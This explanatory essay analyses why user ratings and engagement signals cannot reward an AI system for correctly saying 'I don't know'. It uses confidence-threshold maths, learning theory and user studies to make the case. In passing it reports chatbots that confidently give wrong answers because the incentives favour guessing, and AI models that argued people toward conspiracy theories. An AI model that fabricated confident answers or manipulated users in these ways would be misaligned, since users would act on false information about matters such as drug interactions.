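# Why behavioural feedback cannot reward correct abstention by AI systems

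## What is behavioural feedback, and when is it correct for an AI system to abstain?

Behavioural feedback is information about an AI system's responses taken from what its users do, such as the ratings they leave, the suggestions they accept, the messages they send next and whether they come back the following day. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants use it to train their models and to decide which version to release. A system abstains when it withholds the answer or action that the user asked for, for instance by replying "I don't know". Sometimes that is the best response available. According to one argument, behavioural feedback will count against the system even then, because people prefer to get an answer and never see the mistake that abstaining prevented.

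Suppose a user who takes the contraceptive pill asks a chatbot whether she can also take St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood. She should not rely on the combination, because the herb speeds up the breakdown of the pill's hormones and can make the pill fail. Whether the chatbot correctly warns her or wrongly says the two are safe together, she sees a short, confident paragraph, and nothing on the screen shows her whether it is wrong. If it replies that it isn't sure and that she should ask a pharmacist, she sees that she has no answer and has to ask someone else. She will probably press thumbs up or thumbs down, rephrase the question or close the window before she has any independent evidence about the drug.

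Chatbots have uneven knowledge of drug information. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* tested the three systems on drug-information queries from Thailand. ChatGPT was fully correct on general product information and adverse effects, but all three did poorly on herbal supplements, children's medicines and drug identification. The pattern is rough because each category had only four questions, but a user has no way of knowing whether her question is of a kind the chatbot answers well or poorly.

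### Ways of withholding an answer

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, groups the reasons to abstain by whether they concern the question, the model or human values. The question may have no answer, or may lack the information needed to answer it. The model may not know the answer. Answering may also conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. The survey's scheme scores each of the three between 0 and 1, and the system abstains outright if any score is zero, so it can withhold a harmful answer even when the model is confident.

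OpenAI (2025) gives an example of abstaining for lack of knowledge in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a string of characters that a standard formula computes from the text. A model that has not memorised the string should express uncertainty and recommend a tool that can compute it. Other questions, such as one about a birthday that nobody recorded, are unanswerable even for a better model. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests models on questions of this kind, and also counts a reply as abstention when it points out what is wrong with the question.

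A clarifying question withholds the answer for one turn. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. In the approved reply, the model asks for the name on the label. The document rejects both "It looks like ibuprofen" and a bare "I can't answer that". But because asking delays the answer, the model should sometimes make an assumption instead. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, for example, it should assume the user means the city in New York, mention the assumption and answer.

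A hand-off sends the user to a person, such as the pharmacist above or a shop employee authorised to approve a refund. Suggestion tools abstain through silence. A code editor with nothing good to propose shows nothing, and the programmer may not notice that it abstained.

Justified refusal differs from all of these. The system declines because fulfilling the request would do harm, whether or not it knows the answer. Knowing the answer usually makes the harm worse, since accurate instructions for making a poison are more dangerous than inaccurate ones. The person asking might have been pleased with the instructions, but the harm would fall on someone else, who leaves no rating.

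Wen and colleagues class "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. When weighing consequences, it makes more sense to treat such a reply as a hedged answer, because the user may act on the guess.

### The confidence threshold

An abstention is correct when it leaves the user, or others affected, better off than the answer the system would otherwise have given (the withheld answer). The system cannot be sure at the time whether the withheld answer is right, so the decision has to rest on probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is right, $b$ the benefit of a right answer and $c$ the cost of a wrong one, and let abstaining be worth 0. On average, answering is worth

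$$p\,b-(1-p)\,c,$$

which exceeds 0 exactly when

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

The fraction on the right is the confidence threshold. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good ($b=1$ and $c=3$), the threshold is 3/4. A system that is 80% sure should answer, because answering gains 0.2 on average. One that is 70% sure should abstain, because answering would lose 0.2 on average.

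In ten cases like the second, the withheld answer would have been right seven times. Answering all ten would gain 7 and lose 9, so abstaining is the better policy, yet anyone who checked the abstentions one by one would find most of them unnecessary. Whether an abstention was correct therefore depends on the whole group of cases that look alike to the system. Over-abstention means withholding answers in a group where they would have been right often enough to be worth giving. The rule also assumes that the system is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If the system is wrong about its own $p$, it can answer when it should abstain or abstain when it should answer.

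Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reach the same thresholds by fixing the value of a right answer at 1 and varying the penalty for errors. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, 3 gives 75% and 9 gives 90%. A penalty of 0 makes guessing worthwhile at any confidence. Most tests of language models work this way, since they give "I don't know" no credit. The earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula for the penalty at threshold $t$, $t/(1-t)$, gives 3.

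The question alone does not determine the right value of $c$. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking agrees with the rule above but does not settle when to abstain, because setting a threshold requires knowing how much better each outcome is than the next. OpenAI has since revised the document, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

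Setting abstention at 0 is a simplification too. The cost-based rule goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970 on classifiers that may decline to classify, and that literature gives declining a cost of its own. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of it, places this cost above that of a correct prediction and below that of an error. If abstaining costs the user $a$, the condition for answering becomes

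$$p>\frac{c-a}{b+c}.$$

Chow's version follows from this when a right answer scores 0 and an error loses 1. If declining loses 0.2, the system should predict only when it is more than 80% sure, which is the worked example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). For the user with the herbal remedy, suppose the burden of a trip to the pharmacist equals the benefit of a right answer, so $a=1$. Her threshold then drops from 75% to 50%. A hand-off that reliably gets her the right answer with little trouble raises her threshold above 75%, because abstaining then has positive value. When a refusal is justified, no confidence is high enough for the system to answer, because even a right answer does net harm once people outside the conversation are counted.

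### From what users do to what models do

Behavioural signals can be explicit or implicit. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes experiments with thumbs up, thumbs down, "love" reactions and written comments. The researchers also used an implicit signal, which was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Meta's general assistant, adds the mood of the user's next message and whether the user returns the next day. For coding assistants, the obvious signals are whether the user accepts the suggested code and whether that code is still there later.

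Explicit signals are scarce. In Han and colleagues' data, about 0.1% of the assistant's messages received a love reaction. Implicit signals come with nearly every exchange, and politeness distorts them less. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users, notes that a shopper who politely gives up still buys nothing. But implicit signals are harder to interpret. A user who writes again after "I don't know" may be happy to keep talking or may be repeating the question in irritation, and a count of re-engagement (another message after a response) records both in the same way.

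These signals reach the model by three routes.

Behavioural feedback can be used directly as reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company behind the code editor Cursor computes rewards from users' responses to its coding model, Composer. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live use, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and redeploys it. OpenAI also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward signals in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days.

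Because so few responses get a rating, a company can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating and use it to score every response. Han and colleagues trained one on a million examples, labelling a response 1 if it had received a love reaction and 0 if it had not. An "I don't know" therefore becomes a negative example whenever it gets no love reaction, even if nobody disliked it. The resulting model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, and filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this. That reward can protect a refusal of a dangerous request, but it was not designed to protect an honest admission of ignorance about a herbal remedy.

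Nie and colleagues found a similar bias against clarifying questions. Users tended to give a thumbs up to the concrete answer rather than to the clarifying question before it, so a model trained to predict this feedback favoured long answers over questions. The team judged such models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and instead used them to help rank candidate responses and choose which to train on.

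Behavioural feedback can also shape a product through live comparison tests, in which a company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what the groups do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the data it examines from these tests before a launch. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of traffic for a week, then compared how many people engaged and how much those people did. Such a test does not train the model, but its results determine which model the public gets, so user behaviour can matter even when every reward in training came from somewhere else. The measure is an average over all conversations, and it does not distinguish a gain due to better answers from one due to fewer admissions of ignorance.

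The last two routes can be combined. Han and colleagues found that, across ten versions of the Meta assistant, their reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the love reactions users later gave. They propose using the score, alongside checks on factuality and safety, to block releases that would do worse.

### The argument in two parts

The case against behavioural feedback rests on two claims. The first is that users respond better to an answer than to an abstention, even when abstaining would serve them better. The second is that users cannot see the error that an abstention avoided, and often cannot recognise an error in an answer they received. *Learning through Discernment* turns the second claim into a working rule that systems learning on the job should trust a user's verdict only when the user can check the result.

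Either claim can hold without the other, and the drug example shows what each would do alone. Suppose users give +1 to an answer they take to be right, −3 to one they find to be wrong and 0 to "I don't know". If they catch every error, their ratings reproduce the 75% threshold, and feedback teaches exactly the right amount of abstention. If they still catch every error but resent abstention and rate it −1, the ratings favour answering from 50% confidence upwards. If they instead rate "I don't know" fairly, at 0, but catch no errors, every answer gets +1 and guessing beats abstaining at any level of confidence.

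So the problem described by the information claim is enough by itself to do serious damage. The preference claim is harder to assess, because a mark of −1 for abstaining might be fair. If abstaining really leaves the user that much worse off, the formula above gives 50% as the correct threshold. Preference distorts the feedback only to the extent that users punish abstention more than it harms them, and a low rating does not show how much of the punishment is excessive.

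In real tasks, either can occur without the other. A programmer whose code crashes sees the error within seconds but may still prefer a failed attempt to none, often reasonably, since a bad draft can be a starting point. The user with the contraceptive pill may be happy to be sent to a pharmacist, but she might have been just as happy if the chatbot had told her the combination was safe.

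## Why can the user not see the error that was avoided?

The answer a chatbot could give to a question is either right or wrong, and the chatbot either gives it or withholds it. The user sees the following in each of these four cases.

| | The available answer is right | The available answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot answers** | A confident paragraph | A confident paragraph, sometimes with a visible sign of error |
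| **The chatbot abstains** | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

The two cells in the bottom row are identical. A user can react only to what she sees, so her rating, her next message and whether she returns cannot depend on which cell she is in. Suppose two chatbots each say "I don't know" a thousand times, and the confidence threshold for answering is 75%. One would have been right in 950 of those cases, so it abstains far too much. The other would have been right in 300, so it abstains correctly. Their makers would receive the same thumbs-down ratings and irritated follow-ups.

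In practice the reactions may differ a little, because chatbots are right more often on easy questions and a user who knows that her question is easy may be more annoyed to get no answer. But her annoyance depends on how hard the question looks to her, which is a poor guide to whether a particular chatbot would have answered it correctly.

Even a user who later learns the right answer can't tell whether the abstention prevented an error. Suppose the user from the earlier example goes to her pharmacist, who tells her not to combine St John's wort with the pill. She still doesn't know what the chatbot would have told her. If it would have warned her correctly, she made the trip for nothing, but if it would have called the combination safe, the abstention may have spared her an unwanted pregnancy. She never saw the withheld answer, so she has no reason to reward the chatbot for withholding it.

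### What an answer earns

The top row of the table causes a different problem, because users miss some of the errors in the answers they do get. Let $p$ again be the probability that the answer is right. Let $d$ be the detection rate, which is the share of wrong answers that users notice before they give feedback. An answer that seems right earns $u$, a noticed error costs $v$, and an abstention earns $r$. A wrong answer passes for a right one with probability $1-d$, so on average answering earns

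$$p\,u+(1-p)\big[(1-d)\,u-d\,v\big],$$

which simplifies to

$$u-(1-p)\,d\,(u+v).$$

In other words, every answer earns $u$, minus a deduction for the errors that users catch. Answering earns more than abstaining as long as

$$(1-p)\,d<\frac{u-r}{u+v}.$$

The left side is the complaint rate, the share of all answers that are wrong and that users notice to be wrong.

Suppose users rate an answer that seems right +1, an error they notice −1, and an abstention −0.3, because they mildly dislike being turned away. The right side is then 0.65. If users catch fewer than 65% of errors, the complaint rate always stays below this, so answering earns more than abstaining even for a system that is always wrong. If users catch 90% of errors, the system still earns more by answering whenever it is more than about 28% sure, whereas the user with the herbal remedy needed it to be 75% sure.

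These ratings combine two faults, since users both miss errors and judge them too mildly. The next table separates the two faults. The middle column uses the earlier ratings of +1, −3 and 0, which match the user's real gains and losses, and the right-hand column uses the ratings from the paragraph above.

| Share of errors that users notice | Threshold with fair ratings (+1, −3, 0) | Threshold with the milder ratings (+1, −1, −0.3) |
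|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 35% |
| 90% | 72% | 28% |
| 75% | 67% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

Fair ratings still work quite well when users miss a few errors, but they fail once users miss most of them. When users detect 25% of errors, the AI system no longer has an incentive to abstain, even though the users have no prejudice against "I don't know".

A company could try to compensate by penalising noticed errors more heavily. With $u=1$, $r=0$ and a detection rate of 10%, the penalty must be 39 to restore the 75% threshold. But the company has to know the detection rate to set the right penalty. If users actually notice 90% of errors, a penalty of 39 raises the threshold above 97%, and the system withholds many good answers.

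The share of errors that users notice varies by task. Programmers see many coding errors as soon as they run the code, while an error about a drug interaction may never be noticed. Suppose a system is 60% sure of its answer and users rate it fairly. If they notice 90% of errors, the system gets the best ratings by abstaining, but if they notice only 20%, it gets the best ratings by answering. Users would want it to abstain in both cases, and probably more so in the second, because they can discard an answer they know is wrong but will act on one they believe. Feedback therefore discourages guessing most when users notice most errors, which is also when guessing does the least damage.

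For a justified refusal, the detection of errors is beside the point, since an accurate answer to a harmful request earns the full $u$.

### Many error rates, one complaint rate

Training a model on ratings gives it the wrong incentive. But even a company that wants to set the threshold in the user's interest, and treats the feedback only as evidence, faces an identification problem, because different states of the world would produce the same data.

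Complaints measure only the product $(1-p)\,d$. If users complain about 5% of answers to some type of question, the system may be 95% accurate with users noticing every error, or 50% accurate with users noticing one error in ten. Using the earlier values, where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −3, each answer benefits the user by 0.8 on average in the first case and harms her by 1 in the second. The company should therefore have the system answer all such questions in the first case and abstain from all of them in the second. More conversations would give the company a more precise estimate of the complaint rate, but would not help it tell which case it is in.

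The same ambiguity affects comparisons over time. If the complaint rate falls from 5% to 3% after an update, the model may be making fewer mistakes or mistakes that are harder to spot, and training on complaints rewards both equally.

The system's own confidence can't settle the matter, because checking its calibration requires counting the errors. Users also complain about correct answers they dislike or disbelieve, which adds a third unknown.

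Complaints still carry some information. Each genuine complaint corresponds to a real error, so the error rate is at least the rate of genuine complaints. If users rightly object to 30% of answers of some type, accuracy there is at most 70%, and a system with a 75% accuracy threshold should stop giving them. A low complaint rate, however, doesn't show that the error rate is low. Complaints can also rank types of question by risk if users are equally good at spotting errors in all of them. In that case, if users objected to legal answers ten times as often as cooking answers, the legal answers would be wrong ten times as often. But the ranking doesn't show how high the risk must be before the system should abstain.

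### Learning when only answers bring feedback

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem since 2000, when Helmbold, Littlestone and Long published a paper on "apple tasting". A learner inspects apples one at a time and either eats each one or throws it away. It finds out whether an apple was good only if it eats it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) gives the common example of spam filtering, where a user can tell the filter that a delivered message was spam but doesn't see the good messages it blocked. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) compare the learner to a company that learns about applicants only by interviewing them. For a chatbot, answering corresponds to eating the apple and abstaining to throwing it away.

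One-sided feedback of this kind limits learning less than it might seem to. The standard measure of success is regret, the number of mistakes a learner makes beyond those of the best rule in a fixed class of rules. *Apple Tasting* (2023) counts a class as learnable if the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that any class learnable in the easiest standard setting, where the learner sees the truth after every round, remains learnable when the learner sees the truth only after eating.

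How fast the learner improves depends on the class of rules. Devale and colleagues analyse a version in which the learner also chooses the order of the apples. They find that when no rule in the class has to be perfect, regret grows either roughly with the square root of the number of apples or in direct proportion to it. With square-root growth, a hundred times as many apples bring about ten times the regret, so the regret per apple falls by a factor of ten. With proportional growth, the regret per apple does not fall. This happens when the class is so flexible that it can fit any pattern of good and bad on arbitrarily large sets of apples, so the apples already eaten are no guide to the next one.

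To learn, the taster has to eat some apples that it would otherwise throw away, which researchers call exploration. An exploring chatbot would sometimes answer questions on which it now abstains, and users' reactions would show how good those answers are. Some users would get worse service so that the company could collect this data. At the values used above, a thousand exploratory answers at 70% confidence would leave users worse off by 200 in total, and the company would be running this experiment on people asking about their medicines. Randomly chosen answers of this kind also allow statisticians to estimate how an abstaining classifier would have done on the cases it declined.

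Apple tasting assumes, however, that the learner can tell when it has accepted a bad apple. A user who accepts a wrong answer often notices nothing, a case covered by a more general theory called partial monitoring. In a partial monitoring game, the learner's action and an outcome set by the world determine a loss and a signal, and the learner sees only the signal. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) recounts that Piccolboni and Schindelhauer introduced finite versions of these games in 2001 and showed that some are hopeless. Bartók and colleagues then began sorting the games into four classes, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for games against an adversary. The examples in the table below apply the four classes to abstention, with regret now measured in lost value.

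| Class | Example | Growth of regret over $T$ questions | Rough size for a million questions, constants aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Refusing is best whether or not the answer is right | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Answering always shows whether the answer was right | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
| Hard | Only a separate, costly check shows whether the answer was right | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | No available action shows whether the answer was right | $T$ | 1,000,000 |

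If users notice no errors at all, the choice between answering and abstaining is hopeless, since neither action gives the learner any signal about accuracy. It remains hopeless if users notice some errors at an unknown rate. An answer can then be right, wrong and noticed, or wrong and unnoticed, and users are silent both when it is right and when it is wrong and unnoticed. The learner needs to tell these two cases apart, because a right answer is worth +1 to the user and an unnoticed wrong one is worth −3.

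With a 5% complaint rate, a learner receives the same data whether accuracy is 95% or 50%, so it will answer the same share of questions in both cases. Each abstention forgoes 0.8 if accuracy is 95%, and each answer loses 1 if accuracy is 50%. The best compromise is to answer four questions in nine, which loses about 0.44 per question in either case. Any other share loses more in one of the two cases, and further experience does not reduce the loss.

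Exploration is enough when answering shows whether the answer was right, at least on questions that resemble one another. It is also enough when users notice only some errors, if the company knows from an outside source what share they notice. The company can then estimate the error rate by dividing the complaint rate by this detection rate, though the estimate gets noisier as the detection rate falls. When the company doesn't know the detection rate, exploration produces more answers, some with complaints and some without, but doesn't show how many of the answers without complaints were wrong.

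### How often people notice a wrong answer

How much this matters in practice depends on $d$. No single figure exists for $d$, but several experiments suggest that it is low when people ask about things they don't already know.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let people decline to answer. They chose questions that the AI model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. The figures were 44% and 3% in a replication that used prerecorded wrong answers, and 35% and 1% when the advice appeared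 without anyone asking for it.

Across the conditions without money at stake, people without AI answered correctly 27.5% of the time and people with it 9.2%, so some people with AI must have given up a correct answer of their own for the AI's wrong one. One of the experiments also measured confidence, which averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without. People who had recognised the advice as wrong are unlikely to have felt so sure.

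Money had a small effect. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, which makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence. In the experiment that also measured confidence, participants with AI and money at stake still declined only 2% of the time, though they were right on just 17% of questions. They consulted the AI slightly less often, on 4.9 questions out of six instead of 5.4. When the next experiment repeated the payment rule at every question, participants with AI declined 8% of the time, up from 2%.

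This evidence on detection is indirect. Marcoccia and colleagues measured whether people said "I don't know" themselves, and did not ask them to judge or rate the AI's answer. They also picked obscure details and a model that would fail on them, while some stronger models were often right on all but the hardest question. People might be warier of an AI they had seen fail, or less wary of one that is usually right. If reliability makes people check less, $d$ will fall as $p$ rises, and a falling complaint rate will overstate the improvement.

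In a second experiment, which measured belief in the chatbot more directly, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Each person submitted one prompt and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the chatbot more credible when its style was more conversational, even when the claim was blatantly wrong.

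Liao and Sundar also varied the means of checking. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to click one, and some had none of these. Trust fell only among those who clicked. When clicking was optional, nearly half clicked. People who choose to check may be more suspicious to begin with, so the button may not explain the whole drop in trust. If everyone who clicked recognised the error and nobody else did, the detection rate would be just under 50%, even with a checking tool beside the answer, and under the milder ratings above the system would still do best to answer every question.

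Style also makes a good rating hard to interpret. Research at Radboud University, summarised on its page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, found that users rated a fluent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave right answers. Users may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed some and forgiven them because the answers were well written. Either way, a company could not tell from those ratings alone which chatbot was accurate. *Why we believe chatbots*, a review article, likewise argues that trust in chatbots depends more on the polish of a response than on its accuracy.

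People do detect some errors, however. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), participants rated genuine text as the truest, followed by text with a minor fabrication and then text with a major one. Their likes followed the same order. Warning them about fabrications lowered their trust in the false text but not in the genuine text, and led to more dislikes, but hardly changed the number of likes. The warning had more effect than the icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment, perhaps because participants here judged a piece of text, while Liao and Sundar's judged a chatbot they had just talked to. People caught small errors least often, and these may make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

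### When users do find out

The natural objection is that some users do discover errors, because they check the answer, run into trouble, or already know the right one. If enough of them do, errors will hurt a system's feedback more than abstentions do, and the argument is much weaker.

People who already know the answer are unusual, though. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had written. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but it was a qualitative study of poetry workshops and had nothing to do with memory. Illingworth caught the error only because he had written the paper, and says he could not have spotted it in a summary of someone else's. Most people ask for a summary because they haven't read the paper.

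Some users quiz chatbots on purpose. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), a thesis on how people hold chatbots to account in real conversations, lists asking questions they already know the answer to as one of their practices. Such tests produce well-founded complaints, but only about questions the users didn't need help with. A company that assumed users catch errors as often in all other conversations would badly underestimate how many errors its chatbot makes.

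Some users discover an error only after they have rated the answer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which AI models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. People whom the AI had argued towards the theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative than those whom it had argued out of one, and they reported greater trust in AI. Later corrections reversed the effect on belief. This was deliberate persuasion rather than an honest mistake, and people may have enjoyed the conspiratorial conversation for other reasons. But a user would also rate a mistaken answer before learning the truth, and users seldom go back to change a rating.

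However, she may stop using the chatbot, so return visits can reveal errors that ratings miss. This is the most serious version of the objection. But her departure is hard to trace to its cause, because by Thursday she may have had thirty other conversations, and the company sees only that she left. If the company compares two versions of the chatbot over a week, it will also miss any error that takes longer than a week to surface, as a harmful drug combination easily could.

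The objection is strongest where the task exposes the error before the user gives feedback, as when a programmer's code crashes. Many bugs don't show up on the first run, but for those that do, $d$ is close to 1 and answering comes close to honest apple tasting. A coding tool can then learn from its failures which suggestions to hold back. Whether it holds back the right number depends on how harshly programmers judge a failed attempt compared with no attempt.

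## Do people rate a wrong answer above "I don't know"?

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States each read 18 questions with an AI system's responses, which included correct answers, false answers and refusals. People were most satisfied with the correct answers. They rated the false answers less accurate and were less satisfied with them, but they were still far more satisfied with them than with the refusals.

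The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of general questions such as what happens if you swallow gum. To make a correct response, the researchers gave GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro the reference answer and asked for two short sentences. To make a false one, they had the model change some important information in the correct response while keeping it believable. For example, when the question is whether American lawyers can lie for their clients, the correct response is that strict ethical rules forbid it, and the false response is that lawyers may exaggerate details if it helps the case. The refusal was always "I'm unable to answer that question" or a near-identical sentence. Some participants also saw a reason for the refusal, either that the system had found too little relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

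One of the five groups of participants saw no refusals. The others saw either two or four, with or without reasons. Half of the remaining responses were correct and half were false. The table gives average satisfaction on a scale from 1 ("not at all satisfied") to 5 ("completely satisfied"). The last column is the average across all three kinds of response, weighted by how often each appeared.

| Refusals among the 18 responses | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals | All responses |
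|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 |
| Two, without reasons | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Two, with reasons | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
| Four, without reasons | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Four, with reasons | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were frequent, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to rule out chance. Even the highest-rated refusals scored a full point below the false answers, so a company that chose a version by average rating would choose the one that never refused, which was wrong half the time. A user with a confidence threshold of 75% would have been better off if that version had refused every question.

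Refusing did not indirectly improve a system's ratings by suggesting that it answers only when it has good grounds. Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused no more accurate than those of a system that never did. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically recognise caution as discernment. But the refusals in this experiment showed no discernment, because half the answers were false in every group and refusing had not weeded out the false ones. Users might give more credit to a system whose refusals did reduce the share of false answers, provided they could tell that this was happening.

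### Rating a response and rating a system

At the end of the session, participants also rated the system as a whole for qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. Refusals made no significant difference to these ratings. The system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher than the others on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.28, so refusals could still lower ratings modestly.

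In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) found a similar tolerance for a tool that abstains. Their 108 participants read phrases from shoppers' wish lists and decided whether each described a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions from what they believed was software. On the ambiguous phrases, the software gave one group correct suggestions, gave another wrong ones and abstained for the third. The groups rated its performance 6.00, 5.75 and 5.89 out of 7, respectively. The differences were not significant, but groups of about 36 people may have been too small to reveal a slight difference. The abstentions also inconvenienced these users little, since they could read the phrase and decide for themselves.

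Users' ratings in this experiment neither penalised nor rewarded abstaining, although it helped people a good deal. On the ambiguous phrases, participants chose the right label 76% of the time with correct suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. If a right suggestion gains 7 points of accuracy and a wrong one loses 27, the confidence threshold for making a suggestion is 27/34, or about 79%. The software's makers couldn't have learned this from the ratings. More than half of the people who received wrong suggestions said the suggestions hadn't influenced them.

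Averages can also hide differences between users. Nahar and colleagues measured participants' "need for cognitive closure", a preference for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. People with a high need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the ones that did. They were also worse at telling false answers from correct ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 among people with a low need for closure. The users most inclined to reward a system for always answering are therefore somewhat less likely to notice when it is wrong.

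People's views on abstention in principle poorly predict how they rate it in practice. The same participants agreed (4.12 out of 5) that refusing is more ethical for an AI system than risking giving false information.

### Doubtful answers and known errors

Nahar and colleagues argue that satisfaction and perceived accuracy are distinct judgments, and that people value a definite response for its own sake. If so, users' dislike of abstention isn't due only to their failure to notice errors, and showing them the errors might not remove it.

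But the averages don't show that anyone preferred an answer they knew to be wrong. Participants rated the false answers at about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, which suggests doubt more than disbelief, though the same average could come from some people believing the answers and others rejecting them. In the group with two unexplained refusals, for example, 72% of readers might have believed each false answer and rated it just as readers rated the correct ones, while the other 28% recognised it as false and gave it 1 for both accuracy and satisfaction. The averages would then be 3.06 for accuracy and 2.98 for satisfaction, exactly as Nahar and colleagues report. In that case, people who spotted an error liked the answer slightly less than a refusal, which averaged 1.23 for satisfaction. Alternatively, nearly everyone may have had mild doubts and been mildly satisfied anyway. Comparing satisfaction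 among only those participants who were sure an answer was false would help to decide between these explanations.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people's ratings of a chatbot change when they learn whether its answer was correct. Each of 5,151 American users of generative AI saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either correct or incorrect, and most versions also carried an indicator of how much to trust it, such as a "high confidence" label, a figure of 30% or icons for sources. Participants rated the chatbot, learned on the next screen whether the answer was correct, and rated the chatbot again.

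Before they learned the truth, people rated correct answers only slightly higher for accuracy than incorrect ones, at 3.78 versus 3.63 out of 5. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points over low confidence, about as much as being correct did. Once people learned the truth, the kind of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust or general impression of the chatbot, while correctness had a very large one. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, the average impression fell by 1.85 points when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.43 when it was right.

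Trust fell further on average after high-confidence answers (0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly. But high confidence had also made the answers seem more accurate at first, so part of the larger fall may only reflect a higher starting point.

Nahar and colleagues found that people rated false answers above refusals, while Warren and colleagues found that correctness strongly affected ratings. These findings are compatible because neither experiment compared a known error with an abstention. Nahar and colleagues didn't tell participants which answers were false until the session was over, and Warren and colleagues never showed anyone an abstention. Even a chatbot with 30% confidence gave an answer. If satisfaction with a false answer fell from 2.98 by the 1.85 points seen in Warren and colleagues'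 experiment, it would be 1.13, just under the 1.23 for an unexplained refusal. This rough calculation mixes satisfaction with an answer and impressions of a chatbot, so it only suggests that a known error and an unexplained refusal might get about the same rating.

That would still be a bad incentive. Suppose users noticed every error and gave each one the lowest possible mark. With 3.75 for a correct answer and 1.23 for a refusal, answering would earn more than refusing whenever

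$$3.75\,p+1\,(1-p)>1.23,$$

which means at any confidence above about 8%. With the better-received refusals, at 1.91, the threshold would be about 33%. Making errors visible would help a great deal, since at present even answers that are always wrong outscore refusals. It wouldn't bring the threshold anywhere near 75%, because people put a refusal so close to the bottom of the scale that hardly any room remains below it for a harmful mistake.

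### What people make of uncertain advisers

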